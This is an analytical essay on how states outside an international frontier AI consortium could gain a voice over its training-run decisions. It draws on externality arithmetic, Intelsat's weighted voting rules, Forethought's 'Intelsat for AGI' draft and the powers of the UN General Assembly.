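# Giving non-member states a voice over an international AI consortium's scaling decisions

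## Why a consortium might discount outsiders, and what a voice could change

A frontier AI consortium is an organisation through which several states jointly develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, usually while banning such development elsewhere. States become members by joining its founding treaty. Every other state is a non-member, or outsider, even if it receives money or technology from the project. So far the idea exists only in proposals. In these proposals, the members make the scaling decisions (whether to start, continue or resume training a more capable system), but an accident with that system could harm people anywhere. A voice is any formal means by which outsiders can influence such a decision, from receiving information to a veto.

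### Who would be outside

Proposals draw the line between members and outsiders in different places. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies, which would build very large computing clusters and conduct frontier training runs. Under that plan, any state without close ties to Washington is an outsider. The draft "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, has nine founding states, all of them intelligence partners of the United States or important to the supply of computer chips, though other states may buy in later. Forethought concedes that this group is unrepresentative of most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible start. *Multinational AGI Consortium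 (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the most inclusive of the three and would open membership to all states. Even there, a state that declines to sign is an outsider, and members would restrict its access to advanced AI chips.

Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, modelled groups of states that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In their model, members do best by keeping the group as small as possible while still strong enough to act, and by excluding states that would change the level of cooling the group prefers. If an AI consortium formed in the same way, the states most likely to object would be the ones without a seat. But a consortium that wants to ban frontier training elsewhere also has a reason to include more states, because it needs many governments to enforce the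 ban. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expect a trade-off in which a club of like-minded states decides more easily but may find it harder to enlist others afterwards.

### The members' calculation and the world's

Economists call a harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality, and Ho and colleagues apply the term to dangerous AI capabilities. A simple inequality shows how an externality could distort a scaling decision.

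Suppose the members must choose between pressing on with a larger training run and stopping. Pressing on brings them a benefit, Bm. It also carries a probability, p, of a catastrophe in which they lose Lm. Members who count only their own gains and losses press on if

Bm > p × Lm.

Outsiders have a benefit and a loss too, Bo and Lo. Counting everyone, pressing on is worthwhile only if

Bm + Bo > p × (Lm + Lo).

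The numbers here and in the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates. Let Bm = 10, Bo = 2, p = 0.05, Lm = 100 and Lo = 300. The members gain 10 against an expected loss of 5, so they continue scaling. They should stop, because the world as a whole gains 12 against an expected loss of 20. Outsiders bear 15 of that 20, and this 15 is the decision's outsider risk.

Whether the members' choice differs from what is best for the world depends on p. With the same benefits and losses, the members would stop for their own sake once p rose above 10 per cent (10 ÷ 100), whereas the world should stop once p rises above 3 per cent (12 ÷ 400). Below 3 per cent, the world as a whole gains from continuing, and the members continue. Between 3 and 10 per cent, the members take a risk that the world as a whole should refuse. If a catastrophe would also destroy the members, their own loss already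 gives them a reason to stop.

The actual width of the band is unknown. Hausenloy and colleagues expect developing states to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous AI, which would make Lo large, but they don't measure it. It is also unclear how a consortium would affect p. Forethought argues that a project far ahead of its rivals could pause for months at a time, which a company in a race could not. Under the same draft, the project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Outsiders could therefore face less risk with a consortium than without one, but still more than they would accept.

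Two further terms show where a voice could act. Let w be the weight that members give to outsiders' losses, from 0 (they ignore them) to 1 (they count them like their own). To internalise outsider risk is to raise w. Let C be the cost to members of overriding outsiders who object, whether in lost time, lost cooperation or damage to their reputation. Members then press on only if

Bm > p × (Lm + w × Lo) + C.

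In the example, a weight of one-third is enough by itself, because it adds 5 to the members' expected loss of 5, and the total of 10 cancels their gain. A cost of 5 with no weight has the same effect. So does a mixture, such as a weight of one-fifth (which adds 3) and a cost of 2.

The decision can therefore change even if members do not treat outsiders as equals. Giving outsiders a weight of one-third lowers the probability at which members stop from 10 to 5 per cent, but between 3 and 5 per cent they would still continue against the world's interest. Closing that gap entirely would take a weight of about 0.78.

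### Four points at which outsiders could matter

**Writing the charter.** The charter settles who votes, on what and by what majority, so an outsider who shapes it influences every later decision. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, shows how much the required majority can matter. His subject is again the reflection of sunlight, which is so cheap that the state wanting the most of it could set the level for everybody. In his model, each state has a preferred level. Each unit above that level causes its citizens a loss of λ, and each unit below it causes a loss of 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. If too much is worse than too little, λ is above one-half. Weitzman proves that total loss is smallest at the level that survives a voting rule under which raising the level takes a share λ of the votes and lowering it takes 1 − λ. He suggests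 requiring three-quarters of the votes to raise it and one-quarter to lower it.

Applied to AI, that would mean requiring a large majority to begin a bigger training run and letting a modest minority halt one. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that all citizens everywhere suffer at the same rates from too much and too little, and Weitzman calls his proposal naïve. The comparison is also imperfect because frontier training is expensive, but in both cases a single body would set the level of risk for everyone.

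Weitzman would ideally have states agree on the share well before the danger is real, while they cannot yet tell which side of the vote they will be on. Under the Intelsat-style draft, a small group would settle the main rules with the United States before inviting others. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also outlines a wider convention in which, once AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other nations to draft treaties. That would let more states in at the start, although a month is very little time for a government that has not prepared.

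**Setting the danger threshold.** A danger threshold is a level of capability or computing power beyond which the consortium's own rules or evidence indicate a risk of catastrophe. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds based on the total computation a training run uses. Runs above the lower one would face monitoring, reporting and audits, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default. The researchers would also lower the limit over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. If only runs above a threshold need special approval, whoever sets the threshold decides how often members and outsiders have an occasion to object.

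**Approving one training run.** In *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for a single world project, work goes ahead once world leaders and AI experts have decided that it is safe and beneficial, so much depends on which leaders and experts decide. Forethought lists major decisions that need a larger majority, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Starting a training run is not on the list, although the general policy on scaling would need a two-thirds majority. This could be a serious gap, because systems may gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. Hausenloy and colleagues consider checks on finished systems insufficient for this reason.

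International law offers a template for approvals of this kind. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up rules for states whose lawful activities might harm other states. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) cover both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of significant harm. They require the acting state to authorise a hazardous activity in advance and to authorise any major change to it separately. The United Nations commentary on the articles lists extra production capacity and the large-scale use of new technology as examples of major changes, and a much larger training run looks similar.

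The articles are an imperfect fit because they apply to harm through physical consequences, which may not cover everything an AI system could do. They also have limited legal force. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the commission's rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them, which falls short of making them a treaty.

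**Restarting after a pause.** If its systems did not prove safe, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence before resuming. Its members would then have idle equipment and staff, and a strong interest in reading that evidence favourably. If the charter requires a new decision to resume, disagreement can keep training stopped, whereas disagreement during a run usually lets it continue. An outsider without enough influence to halt a run might therefore still be able to prevent a restart.

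### Kinds of voice, from weakest to strongest

| Kind of voice | What the outsider can do | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | See the risk assessment and respond to it | The members' estimate of p |
| Consultation | Put its interests to the members before they decide | w, and the estimate of p |
| Vote | Count towards or against the required majority | Who decides; otherwise C |
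| Delay | Hold up the decision for a fixed time | C, and the estimate of p |
| Veto | Stop the decision for good | Who decides |

The ranking reflects formal power. In practice, good information may be worth more than a vote that never affects the result, and a vote that always affects it amounts to a veto.

**Information** can change the consortium's decision only by changing what members believe is in their own interest. In the example, new evidence would have to raise their estimate of p from 5 per cent to 10 before they had a selfish reason to stop, and evidence can just as well lower the estimate. The quality of the information outsiders receive therefore matters. Under the commission's articles, the acting state must share the raw data and the analysis behind its risk assessment. But it may withhold anything vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets,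 and a consortium could plausibly claim that most of its research qualifies.

**Consultation** is meant to influence w. Under the commission's articles, both sides should seek an equitable balance of interests, partly by comparing the importance of the activity to the acting state with the potential harm to the other. The United Nations commentary cites a 1927 German ruling that one must weigh the injury to the neighbour against the advantage gained by the other party, which is close to the inequality above. If the talks fail, the acting state may go ahead, but it must still take the other state's interests into account. The commentary calls this a measure of self-regulation, since w is still set by the party with a reason to keep it low.

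**A vote** can take the decision away from the members, but only if outsiders have enough votes to change the outcome. If they don't, a recorded defeat may still raise C somewhat, because members must override the objection openly.

**A delay**, or suspensive veto, gives outsiders time and burdens the members. The commission's articles contain two mild forms. The acting state must wait up to six months for the affected state's reply before it authorises the activity. If it gave no notice and the affected state demands consultations, the affected state can also request a suspension, and the acting state must then suspend the activity for a reasonable period where appropriate. A delay is a weaker deterrent if the burden is mainly the expense of idle machines and salaries, because members who wait it out have already paid that expense by the end. They then face the original comparison of 10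 against 5, unless the interval has produced new evidence or changed the weight they give to others.

**A veto** means that a scaling decision must also pass the outsiders' own test, which is whether Bo exceeds p × Lo. At a probability of 5 per cent, outsiders gain 2 against an expected loss of 15 and rightly refuse. At 1 per cent they gain 2 against 3 and would still refuse, although the world as a whole would gain 12 against 4. A veto can therefore stop too much as well as too little. The commission rejected a veto for the related reason that an affected state acting in bad faith could paralyse the negotiations.

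### Three tests of a voice

*Is the outsider pivotal?* A voter is pivotal if it can change the outcome by changing its vote, given how the others vote. If a simple majority decides and one member holds more than half the votes, no other voter is ever pivotal, however many seats outsiders have. For the other kinds of voice, the equivalent test is whether the members would have decided differently if the outsider had kept quiet.

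A right to object is of little use to a government that learns of a training run after it has finished, and secrecy makes this likely. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium's work isolated from the internet, and would vet research before sharing it even with scientists from signatory countries. Non-members would be unlikely to hear about a run sooner than those scientists.

An outsider's interest in stopping depends on its own share of the benefits and losses, which members can alter. Forethought proposes giving non-members that refrain from frontier training some equity in the project and access to its models, partly to discourage them from racing or stealing the technology. These benefits also raise Bo.

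The members would not have to pay every outsider to change a decision. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that one outsider state holds the deciding vote and would bear 10 of the outsiders' total loss of 300. If the probability of that loss is 5 per cent, the state's expected loss is 0.5. The members expect a net gain of 5 from going ahead, so they could offer the state 1 for its vote and keep 4. The state would be better off accepting, but the other outsiders would still carry an expected loss of 14.5.

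## Votes inside the project: Intelsat and the draft "Intelsat for AGI"

The most direct way to give other states influence over a consortium is to give them votes in it. Under weighted voting, states hold different numbers of votes, so a leading state can hold most of the votes and still need other states' support for selected decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill based Forethought's draft "Intelsat for AGI" on this principle. He modelled the proposal on Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite system in the 1960s. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

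### What shared voting offers

The likely alternative to shared voting is that the United States builds the most advanced AI alone, or leaves it to American companies, and other governments have no vote. Even a few votes on a few questions would be an improvement, and the leading state has reasons to grant them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States chose to have partners in a satellite network without much foreign pressure, though it had the technology and money to build one by itself. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a purely American network would have spoiled. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

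An AI project would depend on allies more heavily, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands make products for the chip industry that nobody else can currently supply. Their governments could ask for votes in return. Votes suit this bargain because the two sides can negotiate over single percentage points, and the leading state can see exactly how much control it is giving up.

New members' own losses also count in the decision. In the earlier example, the members stood to gain 10 against an expected loss of 5, while outsiders had an expected loss of 15. If states with two-fifths of the outsiders' gains and losses joined, the members would stand to gain 10.8 and lose 11, so a membership that gave all its people equal weight would stop.

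Weighted voting does not give people equal weight, though. Votes usually depend on how much money a member puts in or how much it uses the system, so a state might hold 1 per cent of the votes while bearing 20 per cent of the losses. The other members would then take its losses into account only as far as they needed its vote.

### Intelsat's first rules

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat under temporary rules, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1964). A committee ran the project. Each participant had votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it had agreed to bear. A seat on the committee required a quota of at least 1.5 per cent, although smaller participants could pool their quotas to share a seat.

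The United States held about 60 per cent of the votes through COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose and that also managed the system. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, vote shares were based on estimates of international telephone traffic, but also counted long-distance domestic calls, which favoured the United States because of its calls to Hawaii and Guam. Countries that joined later could claim no more than 17 per cent between them, so the US share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

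Ordinary decisions required a majority of the votes cast, which COMSAT had by itself. On fourteen listed matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest participant's own votes by at least 12.5 points. These matters included the type of satellite, the main budget headings, contracts above $500,000, launches, and charges for use. COMSAT could block any of them but needed votes from other participants to pass one.

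At the start, the other participants had about 40 points between them. Blocking an American proposal required the holders of more than 27.5 of those points, over two-thirds, to refuse. The US share shrank as new countries joined, but COMSAT still needed only 12.5 points from the other participants. At the lowest possible US share, the others would have had 49.5 points, and blocking a proposal would have taken more than 37 of them, or about three-quarters. Adding voters therefore made it easier for COMSAT to win, because it could get the same 12.5 points from a larger total.

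The agreement also limited how long the other members could block some decisions. If the committee had not decided certain early questions of satellite type, budget, contracts or launches within sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5, so COMSAT needed some European support during the first sixty days but none afterwards if those three agreed. As a bloc, the Europeans had something close to a suspensive veto. The United States had insisted on bringing in the other three as a counterweight to Europe, so its influence over who received votes mattered as much to it as the size of the majority.

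The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, which is weak evidence about how well the rule worked. COMSAT may have changed its proposals to win the votes it needed, or the other participants may have given way because they expected to lose. COMSAT also had to supply any information that a representative needed to do the job, so even a participant that never changed a result could use its seat to learn what the project was planning.

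The founders accepted American control partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement committed its parties to negotiate permanent rules that would give all of them a chance to help set general policy. Everyone expected the US technological lead to shrink, and the United States was willing to give up later influence in exchange for speed and control over the first important choices, above all the type of satellite.

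MacAskill copies this two-stage bargain, but it may suit AI badly. Under Forethought's draft, the members would agree on permanent rules within five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The most dangerous scaling decisions might all be made before those rules exist. The leading state's advantage in AI could also grow with time, which would give it less reason to share power later than at the start.

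### The permanent rules

The permanent rules, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), came into force in 1973 and divided decisions among three bodies. Governments sat in the Assembly of Parties, with one vote each. The organizations that invested in the system and used it, usually national telecommunications operators, sat in the Meeting of Signatories. Forethought lists the Meeting's votes as weighted, but under Article VIII each signatory had one vote. Substantive decisions in both the Assembly and the Meeting required two-thirds of those present and voting.

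The Board of Governors designed, built and ran the satellites, and here votes depended on each investor's use of the system. The Board was to have about twenty governors. Five or more small investors from one region could also claim a joint governor, whatever their combined share, up to a worldwide limit of five such governors. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Any excess was split equally among the other governors, so those with the fewest votes gained the most proportionally.

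The Board had to seek unanimity first. Failing that, a proposal could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. A United States with 40 per cent of the votes could block the first route by itself but needed three other governors to block the second, so it could no longer veto a proposal by itself.

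The other members had also gained some power to block American proposals. At least four governors, together holding more than a third of the votes, could stop a proposal by withholding support. With the United States at its cap, they needed just over 33 of the remaining 60 points, or 56 per cent of the non-American vote, compared with more than two-thirds under the first rules.

### What the Assembly could decide

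The treaty describes the Assembly as Intelsat's principal organ, but its powers were uneven.

| Matter | Power of the Assembly | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the treaty | Approve or reject | Member states, by ratifying |
| Specialised services, such as navigation or broadcasting | Authorise in advance | The Assembly |
| Conflict with a treaty that two-thirds of members had joined | Require measures to prevent it | The Assembly |
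| Removing a state that broke the agreement | Decide | The Assembly |
| Appointing the Director General | Confirm the Board's choice | The Board and the Assembly together |
| General policy and long-term aims | Recommend | The Board |
| A member's plan for a separate international system | Recommend | The member |
| Building and running the main satellites | Comment on reports | The Board |

The power most relevant to a consortium is the one over specialised services. If such a service needed separate satellites or costly changes to existing ones, Intelsat had to get the Assembly's authorisation before it began buying equipment. Authorisation required two-thirds of the governments voting, so just over a third could block any such project at the planning stage. A consortium could copy this by leaving ordinary training runs to its managers and requiring authorisation for any run above the danger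 threshold.

On the main satellites, the Assembly had no such power. Article VI of the treaty barred each body from altering, nullifying or delaying another's use of its powers, so the Assembly could not hold up a launch while it debated. The Board had to give proper consideration to the Assembly's recommendations and report what it had done about them and why. This duty might have embarrassed a Board that ignored most governments, but it could not have stopped the Board from acting. The Assembly also met only every two years, unless the Board called an earlier meeting for certain purposes or a third of the members asked for one.

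Small states were best protected against changes to the treaty itself. More than a third of the governments voting could defeat an amendment, whatever they had invested. An approved amendment then needed ratification, either by two-thirds of the members together holding two-thirds of the investment or by 85 per cent of the members regardless of investment. A large investor could block the first route but not the second. In an AI consortium, a similar rule would stop the leading states from weakening a safeguard already in the charter but would not help outsiders get it written in.

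### What non-members received

Only members had seats in the Assembly, so Intelsat is a much stronger precedent for giving weak members a voice than for giving one to non-member states. Non-member states were customers, with no vote on what Intelsat built. Under the treaty in the United Nations Treaty Series, anyone who applied for satellite capacity paid the same rate as members for the same type of use. The Board set the terms of access for operators from non-member states, within general rules set by the Meeting of Signatories. A user who was not a signatory could complain through the Board to the Meeting, which could consider the complaint and express a view.

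This was less harsh than it sounds, because any state in the International Telecommunication Union could join, and the treaty provides for investment shares as small as 0.05 per cent, so a government could get an Assembly vote cheaply. The stakes for states that stayed out were also mostly price and access. Equal charges protect customers well enough, but they do little for bystanders whom the project could harm even if they never use it.

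### The arithmetic of "Intelsat for AGI"

Under Forethought's draft, votes follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project, which founding members would pay for in proportion.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founding members | 15% together | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10% together | Unclear |
| Shares for sale in stages | 23% | Yes for states, no for companies and individuals |

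A state need not join to be in good standing. It qualifies if it has verifiably refrained from unauthorised training runs above a set size and has not attacked a member, for instance by hacking. A state that buys some of the 23 per cent must accept the organisation's rules and becomes a member, so the reserved 10 per cent is the only equity a non-member could hold.

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders would together hold 67 per cent, just over that threshold, so if they agreed, they could pass a major decision even if everyone else opposed it.

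If the founders disagree, the other holders' votes can decide the outcome, though mostly as a group. The eight smaller founders hold an average of about 1.9 points each. If one with an average share votes against a proposal, the remaining founders have 65.1 points and need about 1.5 more. The other holders have 33 points, so they can block the proposal only by withholding nearly all of them. If three founders with average shares vote against, the remaining founders need 5.3 more points, and holders of more than 27 of the 33 would have to refuse.

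MacAskill gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. In his summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree. The treaty text in his appendix omits this condition, so the United States could lose every other founder and still win by collecting 14.7 points from buyers and reserved shares. The condition protects the allies by letting any four founders block a major decision. Neither version gives comparable protection to states outside the founding group.

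### Shares that carry no votes

It is unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes. The draft suggests that it does, because it ties votes to equity, includes the reserve in its distribution of votes, and denies votes to companies and individuals but not to states. But MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members receive on top of what non-members in good standing get. His list for non-members mentions profits, access to models and promises about sovereignty, but not votes.

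Even with votes, these states would probably have no seat on the board of governors, which MacAskill limits to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. He would divide half the reserve equally among the eligible states and the other half by population. India and China would each receive about 1 per cent of the total equity at most, and every other state far less. The shares would also be gifts, so they might not count as investment. Intelsat let small investors from one region share a governor, but the draft has no such rule.

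The ban on company votes creates another problem. If a company buys shares, those shares lose their votes, and everyone else's percentage of the remaining votes rises. The table below shows the effect under the treaty text, assuming that two-thirds means two-thirds of the votes that exist and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| Which shares carry no votes | US share of votes | All founders' share | Smaller founders who must dissent before other votes matter |
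|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 67% | 1 |
| The reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 4 |
| 12% in company hands | 59.1% | 76.1% | 5 |
| The reserved 10%, plus 12% in company hands | 66.7% | 85.9% | None: the US has two-thirds alone |
| All 23% for sale, in company hands | 67.5% | 87.0% | None: the US has two-thirds alone |

If the reserve has no votes, at least four founders must dissent before anyone else's vote can affect a major decision. Under the stricter rule in MacAskill's summary, four dissenting founders would block a decision by themselves, so states outside the founding group could never change the outcome of a major decision, even after buying shares.

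The same calculation might apply to shares that the organisation has not yet sold. MacAskill proposes selling them in stages to pay for successive training runs. Before the first sale, shareholders would hold only 77 per cent of the equity, and the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes. Under the treaty text, it could then take major decisions alone while the members were settling their policies. If unsold and company-held shares count towards the total instead, the US share stays at 52 per cent. The founders together would still have 67 per cent, so the choice between the two readings matters most to America's allies.

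A non-member state could also lose any votes it had if the founders decided it was no longer in good standing. This is a major decision, which they can take without outside support. The conditions for good standing are fairly specific, so the founders could not openly punish a state for voting against them. But they would judge whether it had met the conditions, and a state in a dispute with them might not want to risk an unfair judgment.

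### The vote on a training run

Starting a training run is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so it needs only a simple majority, and the United States could choose the size of a run, fund it and start it without any outside votes. This is a weaker check than Intelsat had in 1964, when COMSAT needed outside votes to choose a type of satellite, fund it and launch it.

The main limit on the United States' discretion would be the scaling policy, which two-thirds of the votes must approve. Its effect would depend on what it required. A policy that named the tests a system must pass before the next, larger run would bind the United States fairly tightly, while a general promise to manage risks would let it decide what counted as managed. The founders hold 67% of the votes, so they could adopt either kind without anyone else's consent. MacAskill doesn't specify who would judge whether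 a run complied, or what would happen to training before the members had adopted a policy. He makes enforcing the organisation's agreements a major decision, so members might be able to challenge a run that broke the policy. But a challenge would also need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it.

The organisation would also control the limit on training elsewhere. The draft sets this limit at 10^27 operations of total computation per training run and lets the organisation change it as the technology develops. Changing the limit is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could lower it alone. Training that non-members had regarded as permitted would then need the organisation's approval.

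These gaps may be oversights, since MacAskill presents the draft as work in progress and expects to be wrong on many specifics. Adding training runs to the list would take one line, but that alone would help only the other founders, because the nine together can win any vote that needs two-thirds.

### MacAskill's reasons and doubts

MacAskill gives the United States a majority mainly because he thinks it would not join otherwise. In his view, the 52 per cent reflects American dominance in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is also American-led, with fewer limits on Washington. US control over ordinary decisions would make the project faster, and the two-thirds rule would restrain the United States on the most important ones.

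His main fear is that a single country or leader could end up in control of systems far more capable than people. Under Forethought's draft, the founders would also have kill switches for the data centres and separate pieces of the encrypted model weights, to protect against an American takeover of the project. Concentrating votes in a few capable allies makes sense for preventing that kind of control. But an arrangement could do this well and still leave outsider risk almost untouched, because accounting for losses to people in states outside the project is a separate aim. The allies would stop a training run that threatened their own position or safety, but they would have less reason to stop one whose dangers fell mainly elsewhere.

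MacAskill calls the choice of founders unjust and defends it only as feasible. He wants non-members to have equity partly because that is fairer and partly to deter racing and theft. Neither reason requires the equity to carry votes, which may be why he left that question open.

His argument from feasibility is plausible for the opening offer but less convincing as a limit on what others could obtain. MacAskill lists threats allies could make, such as withholding chips and chipmaking equipment or barring American AI from their markets, and he recommends that they form a coalition before they negotiate. The European states did this in 1964 to strengthen their bargaining position. They got the 12.5-point rule and the promise of new terms later, even though they had no satellite technology that could rival America's. A coalition that controlled essential chip machinery could probably ask for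 more, both for itself and for outsiders. Whether it would ask on behalf of outsiders is less certain, because each extra vote for them would make the coalition's own votes a little less necessary.

### Changes that would make outsiders pivotal

The founders control major decisions by such a small margin that moving half a point of equity from them to the reserve would end that control. They would then have 66.5 points and need about 0.2 more. But any buyer of a quarter of a point could supply that, and the founders could choose whichever state asked for the least in return.

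Raising the required majority would do more. The next table assumes that all shares carry votes and that the founders agree among themselves.

| Required majority | Points the founders need from others | Points, out of the others' 33, that must refuse in order to block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 0 | Cannot block |
| 70% | 3 | More than 30 |
| 75% | 8 | More than 25 |
| 80% | 13 | More than 20 |

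If the required majority were 75 per cent, the figure Weitzman suggested for raising the level of a shared danger, blocking a decision would take about three-quarters of the votes the founders did not hold. Intelsat's smaller participants would have been in roughly the same position at the lowest possible US share. However, the founders could get the 8 points they lacked entirely from states that had bought shares. Non-members with the reserved 10 per cent could block a decision by themselves only if the required majority were above 90 per cent, and a majority that large would also let a few paying members block almost anything.

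A double majority avoids this problem by counting the reserve separately. A run above the danger threshold would need two-thirds of all votes and more than 5 of the 10 reserved points. India and China would have about 2 of those points between them, so they could not decide the matter without many smaller states. The rule would have to specify whether an absent government counts as a refusal. If it does, a training run could fail because dozens of small foreign ministries had no position on it; otherwise, a few attentive governments would decide for all of them.

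A milder version would follow the 1964 Intelsat rule, which required a set number of points on top of the largest holder's votes. A consortium could require the usual two-thirds plus 3 of the 10 points reserved for non-members. Stopping a run would then take refusals from holders of more than 7 of those points. Members could still win over a minority of non-members with favours, but they would have to persuade several governments, since none would hold 3 points alone.

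All these rules work only if the reserve has votes, training runs count as major decisions, and the founders cannot remove a state's votes while a decision is pending. They would work better if non-members could pool their shares to elect a few governors, as small investors did at Intelsat. A government with 0.03 per cent of the votes is unlikely to employ people who can interpret a safety evaluation, but thirty such governments together might.

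The United States might well refuse a requirement that only non-members' votes could meet. In 1964 it agreed that it would need votes from allies it had helped to choose, and on several early questions the votes of three allies were enough after sixty days. Depending on non-members would be a considerably larger concession, and Intelsat's treaties contain no example of a leading state making it.

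## Oversight by an assembly of all states

States left out of an AI consortium already have votes in the UN General Assembly that they did not have to buy. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote. If the nine founders in Forethought's draft went ahead alone, the other 184 members would hold 95 per cent of the Assembly's votes.

### The case for the Assembly

A training run that went badly wrong could kill people whose governments never invested in the project, so their claim to be heard does not depend on investment. Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly, and a consortium could not take that seat away from a government that voted against its wishes.

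Using the Assembly would also save time, because it already has staff, rules of procedure and diplomats from nearly every country. Governments might need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty for a new world body. The Assembly could also bring more governments into the design of the project. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, warns in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI governance will fail if only a few experts and powerful states design it.

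One vote per state is a crude way to represent people, though. China and India have more than a third of the world's population but only two votes. The 129 least populous members, enough for a two-thirds majority, have less than a tenth of the population. Taiwan's roughly 23 million people have no seat. A large majority in the Assembly could therefore represent only a small share of the risk borne by outsiders. Even so, nearly everyone at risk has a government that can vote in the Assembly, which is not true of any proposed consortium.

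### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss almost any international question and recommend what governments should do, but they need not comply. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget.

| Power | How fast the Assembly could use it | What it could do about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Within days, in an emergency session | Call for a halt, which the consortium may ignore |
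| Approve the UN budget | Normally once a year | Pay for outside experts, or refuse money to a project that the UN funds |
| Create subsidiary bodies | Months to set up, often longer to produce results | Study the risks, but enter a laboratory only with permission |
| Receive reports | Usually once a year | Learn about a run, if the consortium has agreed to report |
| Request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice | Roughly seven months to more than two years | Obtain a view on whether the members are acting lawfully |
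| Debate a Security Council veto | Within ten working days | Hear objections in public, without overriding the veto |

The Assembly can act quickly, so the common criticism that UN oversight would be too slow applies to the court but not to the Assembly. The 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution provides for an emergency session within 24 hours when a veto has stopped the Security Council from dealing with a threat to peace. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call one. On 27 February 2022 the Council referred Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the Assembly, which voted 141 to 5 on 2 March to demand a withdrawal. A three-month training run would leave plenty of time for such a vote.

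But Russia did not withdraw, and a consortium could ignore the Assembly too. The most likely consequence would be lost cooperation, because a government that had just voted to halt the consortium's training run might be less willing to enforce the consortium's ban on training elsewhere. The effect of such votes is disputed, and the Assembly's resolutions on nuclear tests and driftnet fishing had very different results.

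The Security Council could in principle order a halt if it found that the training run threatened international peace. A permanent member that belonged to the consortium would presumably veto the order. Since April 2022, each veto has triggered a General Assembly debate, so states outside the consortium could force the subject onto the Assembly's agenda if one of the Council's fifteen members proposed a halt. Forethought cites the risk of stalemate in the Council as an argument against a UN-led project. That objection is fair if the Council is in charge, but no state has a veto in the Assembly.

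An advisory opinion would come too late for most individual training runs. The court took seven months to answer the Assembly's question about Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, and 28 months to answer its question about climate change. Governments would do better to ask early, and in general terms, whether a state may expose others to a risk of catastrophe without their consent. The answer might not help them, because in 1996 the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, and a consortium's members might claim that their survival depends on AI.

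The Assembly is entitled only to the reports that others have agreed to send. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, reports to the Assembly every year because its statute requires it. Its board must also tell the Assembly and the Security Council when a state breaks its safeguards obligations. A consortium with its own treaty would have no such duties unless its members included them in the treaty. The Assembly's budget power would be similarly limited, because it could not cut off funding for a project that the consortium's members paid for directly.

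### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The Assembly has already used its power to create new bodies for AI. In August 2025, it adopted a resolution establishing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses. A consortium that did defence work could argue that it fell outside both bodies' mandates.

According to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*, the panel's 40 experts give their assessments independently of any government, company or institution, including the UN. They may review existing research and describe what it implies for policy, but may not prescribe a policy. They also have no right to enter a data centre, demand unpublished test results or approve a training run. Their assessments could still help governments with few AI specialists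 to judge a consortium's claims about safety.

The panel's slow reporting limits its usefulness for a particular training run. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, and UN News (2026) reported its preliminary findings in July 2026, 22 months later. An early draft of its terms provided for one report a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that each working group publish something twice a year, which would still be too infrequent for a three-month run. The United Nations now expects thematic briefs as well as regular assessments, and a brief could appear sooner.

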